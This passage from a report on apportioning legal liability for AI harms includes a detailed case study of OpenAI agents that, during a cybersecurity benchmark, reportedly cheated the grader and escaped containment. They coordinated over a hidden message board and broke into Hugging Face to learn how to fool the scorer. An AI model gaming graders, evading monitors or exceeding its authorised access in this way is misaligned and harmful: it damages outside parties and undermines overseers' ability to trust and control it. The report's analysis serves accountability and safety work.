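An economic approach assigns liability to prevent future accidents. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that liability should generally fall on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and nobody spends more on safety than necessary.

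In the hospital case, repairing the grader would cost the developer $200,000, while keeping the monitor and the alarm on would cost a total of $8,000 a year. But if 100 hospitals use pumps repaired by the agent, the monitors and alarms would cost $800,000 a year, and the developer could protect every patient by repairing the grader once. The developer can also prevent the injury alone, whereas the deployer and the hospital would both have to act. On these figures, an economist would probably make the developer pay for everything.

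Guttel and Leshem show why dividing liability can weaken the incentive to take care. In their example, two manufacturers each make one component of a product, and the product causes a loss of 90 only if both components are defective. A component is defective two-thirds of the time if its maker takes no care and one-third of the time if its maker takes care. Taking care costs 16.

| Who takes care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total cost |
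|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4/9 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| One | 2/9 | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Both | 1/9 | 10 | 32 | 42 |

The total cost is lowest, at 36, when exactly one manufacturer takes care. If both are strictly liable, with damages divided in proportion to how likely each maker's component was to be defective, neither has a reason to take care. When both are careless, each expects to pay 20. A manufacturer that alone takes care pays 16 for care plus one-third of the remaining expected harm, or 6.67, for a total of 22.67, so it is better off being careless. When the other is already careful, a manufacturer expects to pay 13.33 if it is careless and 21 if it takes care. Both therefore choose to be careless, and the total cost is 40.

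Putting all the liability on one manufacturer solves the problem. That manufacturer would take care, because it would face a cost of 36 with care and an expected loss of 40 without it. A developer's check on its grader and a deployer's monitor can be related in the same way if either alone would stop a faked repair. Each firm may then save money by relying on the other.

Percentages can also lead firms to spend too much. Suppose in the same example a single defective component is enough to cause the harm. The total cost is 80 if neither manufacturer takes care and 82 if both do. But each prefers to take care whatever the other does, because doing so shifts part of the damages onto the other. Guttel and Leshem conclude that a proportional division can lead to too little care or too much, depending on how the precautions interact.

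The argument is much weaker when liability depends on negligence, because a firm can then escape liability by being careful. In another of Guttel and Leshem's examples, two firms can each take a precaution costing 20 to prevent a harm of 100, and a court would divide the damages 90% to 10%. The firm facing 90% takes care. The other firm would then be the only careless one and would owe the full 100, so it takes care too. If courts set the standard of care correctly, the percentages hardly affect anyone's behaviour.

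Fairness is the main objection to charging the whole loss to the cheapest preventer. A maintenance firm that read a warning about faked repairs and switched off its monitor anyway would pay nothing, because the developer could have prevented the accident at a lower cost. Guttel and Leshem quote a 1989 California appeals court that did not want to let one responsible defendant "escape scot free" while another bore the whole loss. The cheapest preventer may even be the victim. A patient could perhaps have avoided the wrong dose at no cost by asking a nurse to check the pump, but few people would say the patient should bear the loss.

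Calabresi's approach is more persuasive when a legislature is writing rules for thousands of future accidents than when a jury is dividing the blame for one that has already happened. Jurors can still consider the cost of prevention when they judge the developer's conduct, because a developer that could have protected every patient for $200,000 has less excuse for leaving the flaw in.

### Mistakes that distort the shares

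A jury can understand the evidence and still reach bad percentages because someone set up the division badly.

In a case about ChatGPT, a form with separate lines for the developer and the deployer would list OpenAI twice. A jury might give 40% to each role and 20% to the user without noticing that it had put 80% of the blame on one company. That could be right if OpenAI made two serious and independent mistakes, but it would be wrong if both figures rested on the same decision to release the model without reading a sample of its conversations. It is safer to give each company one line and list its separate decisions underneath.

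Formulas don't avoid this problem. If the developer in the hospital case had also been responsible for the monitor, adding the Shapley values for the grader and the monitor would give the developer 5/6 of the blame. Treating the developer as one party would give it 100% and the hospital nothing, because the developer's failures were enough on their own to injure the patient.

A form may also omit people who contributed to the harm. In *K.G.M.*, TikTok and Snap had settled before trial, and the jury divided 100% between Meta and YouTube alone. The 70% is Meta's share of what those two companies were responsible for, not the share of K.G.M.'s illness that Instagram caused.

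In the hospital case, leaving the bankrupt supplier off the form would spread the supplier's 10% over the others. If the jury kept their relative shares the same, the developer's share would rise from 55% to 61%. Under several liability, this would move $1 million of the loss from the patient to the remaining defendants. The patient's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep absent parties off the form, and the developer's lawyers have a reason to add as many as they can.

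California limits the second tactic by requiring proof. In *Blevin v. Coastal Surgical Institute* (2015), excerpted by the legal research company Alexi, an appeals court explained that a defendant who blames someone outside the case must prove that person was at fault. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability* (2017) sets a similar requirement for product cases, where the defendant must also prove that the absent party's fault was a substantial factor in the harm. A developer therefore can't lower its percentage just by saying that some unnamed rater probably liked bad answers. Adding the model itself to the form would create a different problem, because the model has no money to pay its share.

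Jurors can also go wrong by combining injuries that have different causes. Suppose the agent's faulty repairs injure one patient in March and another in May, with damages of $4 million and $6 million. The developer is at fault for both, but the deployer does nothing wrong until April, when it ignores a complaint about the first injury. If the jury considers each injury separately and splits the blame for the second equally, the developer owes $7 million and the deployer owes $3 million. If the jury instead combines the injuries and assigns 60% of the blame to the developer and 40% to the deployer, the deployer owes $4 million, including $1 million for harm it had no part in. Under joint and several liability the error could be much worse, because the first patient could try to collect the whole $4 million in damages for the March injury from the deployer.

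Separating the harms is harder when one person gets gradually worse. A user might have become delusional over months of flattering conversations with two chatbots, and no doctor could say which chatbot caused which symptoms. Schachtman Law's *Avoiding Apportionment in Favor of Joint & Several Liabilities*, a practitioner's critical account, explains that plaintiffs originally had to show how much harm each defendant had caused. Courts later shifted this burden to the defendants, who had to prove their separate shares or be liable for all of the harm. That gives a developer a reason to keep dated logs and old versions of its model. If the user was already seriously ill before the flattering version came out, those records may be the only way to prove it.

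## A worked case: OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set the training rewards, trained the models, run the test and decided how to score it. It has since published more about those choices than companies usually do, so we can work out the blame for each in order, starting with the reward.

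### What the agents stood to gain

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent is given a known flaw in a real program and must turn it into a working attack on an isolated copy. The agent proves its success by submitting a *flag*, a secret value that it should be able to reach only through the attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) also requires an AI judge to read the record of the attempt and confirm that the agent used the flaw it was given.

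OpenAI's internal grader checked only the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents involved had already obtained the right flag by cheating. But some had read the published paper and told the others to expect the second check. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* points out that OpenAI's first account, in July, had said the agents were after the solutions.

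The break-in therefore did not raise the agents' score. Their best response to the actual grader was to submit the flags they had and stop, which would have spoiled the measurement but harmed no other company. Of the five explanations for a harmful act, a false belief about the grader best fits the agents' behavior in the evaluation, where the break-in was not an optimal response.

Adding the missing check would not have helped, because it would have made the agents' belief true and given them a real reason to deceive the scorer. A reward for stopping would have been more useful, because under a grader that checks only the flag, an agent that correctly reports an impossible task still fails it. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with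 one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI says it is now expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 60% to 70% of the tasks are solvable in the standard set-up, according to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*. That would leave about 270 to 360 impossible tasks, more than OpenAI's models had failed to solve. One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI's grader accepted flags that agents had obtained through some other flaw.

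### What training had rewarded

The case for blaming a reward is stronger for training. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. Another agent had to give a post a particular time on a practice social media site that offered no way to set one. It took control of the machine to change the time, and also earned a reward. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the incident and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on.

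The agents had also learned to pass messages through channels they were not supposed to use. OpenAI thinks this began as misgeneralisation from exercises that trained agents to work together, and that later rewards reinforced it.

Training thus rewarded agents for getting round a barrier when the intended route failed, which resembles what they did in July. This does not show that training rewarded attacks on other companies, and OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed. Its evidence is mainly individual examples and rising curves, found by searching old records once it knew what to look for. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

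The research model that drove the break-in took the test alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, which may explain the difference. But OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, so a fair comparison would have to give both models the same budget.

OpenAI can fairly say that it runs too many training tasks to guarantee that each one is solvable as intended. It also points out that a clever shortcut is sometimes what a developer wants. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary, replies that the growing problems were "not that hidden". This is persuasive for the copied library, since someone who read a sample of highly rewarded attempts could have recognised the copying, but less so for rare messages between agents, which staff could easily have missed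 in millions of records.

### What OpenAI knew when it ran the test

OpenAI turned off some safeguards for the evaluation. It had a good reason to turn off its safety filters, because a developer that leaves them on can't learn what the model could do for someone who got past them. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's ordinary filters on, the filters stopped it before it had used any tools in 88.2% of cases, and it made no progress towards an attack in the rest.

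That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because a monitor can raise an alarm without blocking the test. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, and used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. It says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system available in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring since then.

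The instructions also mattered. In later experiments, OpenAI gave agents the system prompt and surrounding software that its customers use, and in some tests the agents' tendency to break into outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. These experiments are preliminary, and such a prompt might also hide some of the ability that the evaluation is meant to measure. Still, OpenAI could easily have tried adding a few sentences telling agents where to stop.

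Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the prompt it used. The benchmark's standard prompt says that the final attack must rely on the given flaw. If OpenAI kept that sentence, the agents ignored it, and their training explains more of what happened. If OpenAI replaced it with something looser, the people who ran the test bear more of the blame.

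The most damaging evidence against OpenAI is what its staff had already seen:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
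| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, closed the gaps they knew about and let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July |

The break-in began on 11 July, four days after the evaluations resumed. By then staff had linked the same benchmark to agents that were getting out of bounds. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put these signs in its headline, and any negligence trial would probably centre on them. OpenAI could reply that, before the break-in, the agents had damaged only its own systems. In *Weirum*, the radio contest case, the court rejected a similar argument, that nobody had yet been hurt.

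OpenAI's own wording could become evidence. Its blog post says that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while its technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have". A plaintiff would quote the blog post, because "should have" comes close to admitting carelessness.

### The benchmark's authors, the software makers and Hugging Face

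ExploitGym, a paper released in May, had already reported most of what a careful tester needed to know. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 of them by routes other than the intended flaw. Some agents decided that the flaw they had been given was useless and looked for new ones. ExploitGym also warned that some tasks might be impossible. The better of its two AI judges agreed with human reviewers on all 58 attempts in a trial.

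Jingxuan He, who co-wrote the paper, said in an interview that the team had expected models to look for shortcuts, but that earlier cheating had stayed inside the test environment (The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026)). Two of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, so the company can hardly say it had no access to these findings.

The authors could have given credit for reporting an impossible task and made the flags harder to work out from their public code. Authors who publish tasks in attacking software arguably also owe testers more advice about containment than someone publishing a trivia quiz would. But *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face has confirmed the authors took no part in OpenAI's deployment. They also had no power to stop it, so their share of the blame should be very small.

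The agents got out through a JFrog product that stores and distributes software packages. OpenAI reported one flaw to JFrog on 6 July, but two days later the agents used a different one that neither company knew about. METR understands that the product was not specifically designed to keep different users' activity apart. OpenAI was relying on it as part of the barrier around its agents, which is a more demanding job than distributing packages. JFrog might bear a little responsibility for the flaws, but OpenAI chose to depend on the product.

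An unidentified customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had also left a test set-up open, so anyone on the internet could run code in it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the agents used it. Leaving it open was careless, though the customer could hardly have expected this result.

Hugging Face had flaws in its systems, and a company that accepts files from strangers should expect attacks. But almost all large systems have undiscovered flaws, so having one is weak evidence of carelessness. Cameron's *The five-day gap* describes how Hugging Face contained the intrusion, rebuilt the affected machines, hired outside specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. A jury would have little reason to reduce Hugging Face's damages unless the company had ignored a flaw it knew about.

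### The agents that refused

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. METR estimates that roughly 1,200 used the message board and 700 joined the attack. It looked more closely at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their task.

Other agents declined. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent paused because it had no permission to harm real systems, then carried on after a second agent sent it "GO".

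The agents were copies of a small number of models, so there is little basis for sorting them into guilty and innocent. An agent that refused may have had the same weights as one that joined, and differed only in its task, the messages it had read and chance. The refusals therefore matter more for judging OpenAI than for judging the agents. They show that the models could sometimes recognise the limit and stop at it, but the conditions of the test often overrode that restraint. The later experiments with the system prompt suggest that a careful operator could have strengthened it.

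### Why computer-crime law fits badly

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue. As Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out, nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, nine days after it began.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest a way round this. One part of the act covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off, in an environment connected to the outside, could be reckless. But the wording they quote applies recklessness only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, so the original difficulty remains.

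The two precedents Cohen and colleagues cite don't remove it either. In *United States v. Morris*, an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche*, a court allowed a claim over a software update that had allegedly damaged a car's system. Morris and Porsche sent software into other people's machines on purpose, whereas OpenAI was trying to contain its agents, though inadequately. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

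British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* suggests the Computer Misuse Act 1990 may not clearly cover a company that was merely negligent or reckless in containing a system.

Courts could avoid the question of intent by treating AI agents like employees. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test, OpenAI would automatically have been liable. Extending this rule to AI agents would be a substantial change to employers' liability, though it is close to what Ayres and Balkin propose.

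On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies on California's computer-crime statute, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes such access. LASST also cites AB 316, a state law which bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy.

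LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, so the early warnings are central to its case. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI could argue that knowing about trouble in its own systems is different from knowing that agents would enter someone else's. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

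The suit may never produce a division of fault. LASST is not the company whose systems the agents entered, so it may have to show that it is entitled to sue. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*), and a judge can order that without assigning percentages of fault. In early October the case was days old, and no court had ruled on it.

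Hugging Face could bring a more natural claim, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue (Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*). He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and a full record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared in July.

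Negligence would suit such a claim better than hacking law, because Hugging Face would not have to prove intent. It could point to the missing monitors, the alert of 27 June and the decision to resume. Its main difficulty would be the limit on claims for purely financial loss, since OpenAI might argue that the costs of investigating and rebuilding were purely financial. Hugging Face could answer that the agents had interfered with its property. It might also have a contract claim, since OpenAI was one of its customers.

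Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* goes further and proposes strict liability, much as Weil does. That rule would change little here, because the evidence of carelessness is already strong.

### An illustrative division

The shares below are this report's own illustration, and no court or investigator has endorsed them. They assume that Hugging Face sues for negligence and that the published accounts are accurate. OpenAI appears on only one line to avoid double counting.

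| Party | Illustrative share | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in all its roles | 90% | 80–100% |
| Hugging Face | 4% | 0–8% |
| Modal's customer, who left a test set-up open | 3% | 0–5% |
| JFrog | 2% | 0–5% |
| ExploitGym's authors | 1% | 0–2% |
| The agents | 0% | 0% |

Of OpenAI's 90%, about 60 points would go to running the test and 30 to training the model. Running the test gets more because the people who did it had specific warnings and easy precautions available, while the people who trained the model faced a more general hazard and may not have noticed how quickly it was growing.

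The disputed fact that would change these figures most is what the decision-makers knew when they let the evaluations resume on 7 July. OpenAI's technical report says that responders had found by 27 June that an ExploitGym run was using an improvised message board, but that the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July incident. Both statements can be true if the responders' finding never reached those leaders. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew.

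| What the people who let the tests resume knew | Running the test | Training | OpenAI in total | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They had good reason to think that the problem was fixed | 45% | 40% | 85% | 15% |
| Colleagues had seen the danger but had not told them | 60% | 30% | 90% | 10% |
| They knew that agents were working together to get out | 75% | 20% | 95% | 5% |

Training's share of the blame in the bottom row is half its share in the top row, even though the training is the same in both. OpenAI should therefore not treat the bottom row as a reason not to change its rewards.

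The split of fault inside OpenAI would make no difference to Hugging Face. If the loss were $20 million and each party paid only its own share, OpenAI would owe $18 million under the shares in the middle row, whichever of its teams was more at fault. If one company had trained the model and another had run the test, the same findings would cost them $6 million and $12 million respectively, so each would have a strong reason to produce its records and challenge the other's. Because OpenAI did both, no opposing party has that reason, and a jury would not need to decide how to divide the fault between training and testing.

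OpenAI still has to apportion blame to know what to repair. If it treated the break-in only as a security failure, it could build better barriers and go on rewarding agents for getting round them. Its published plan addresses both security and rewards. OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and it is adding graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did.
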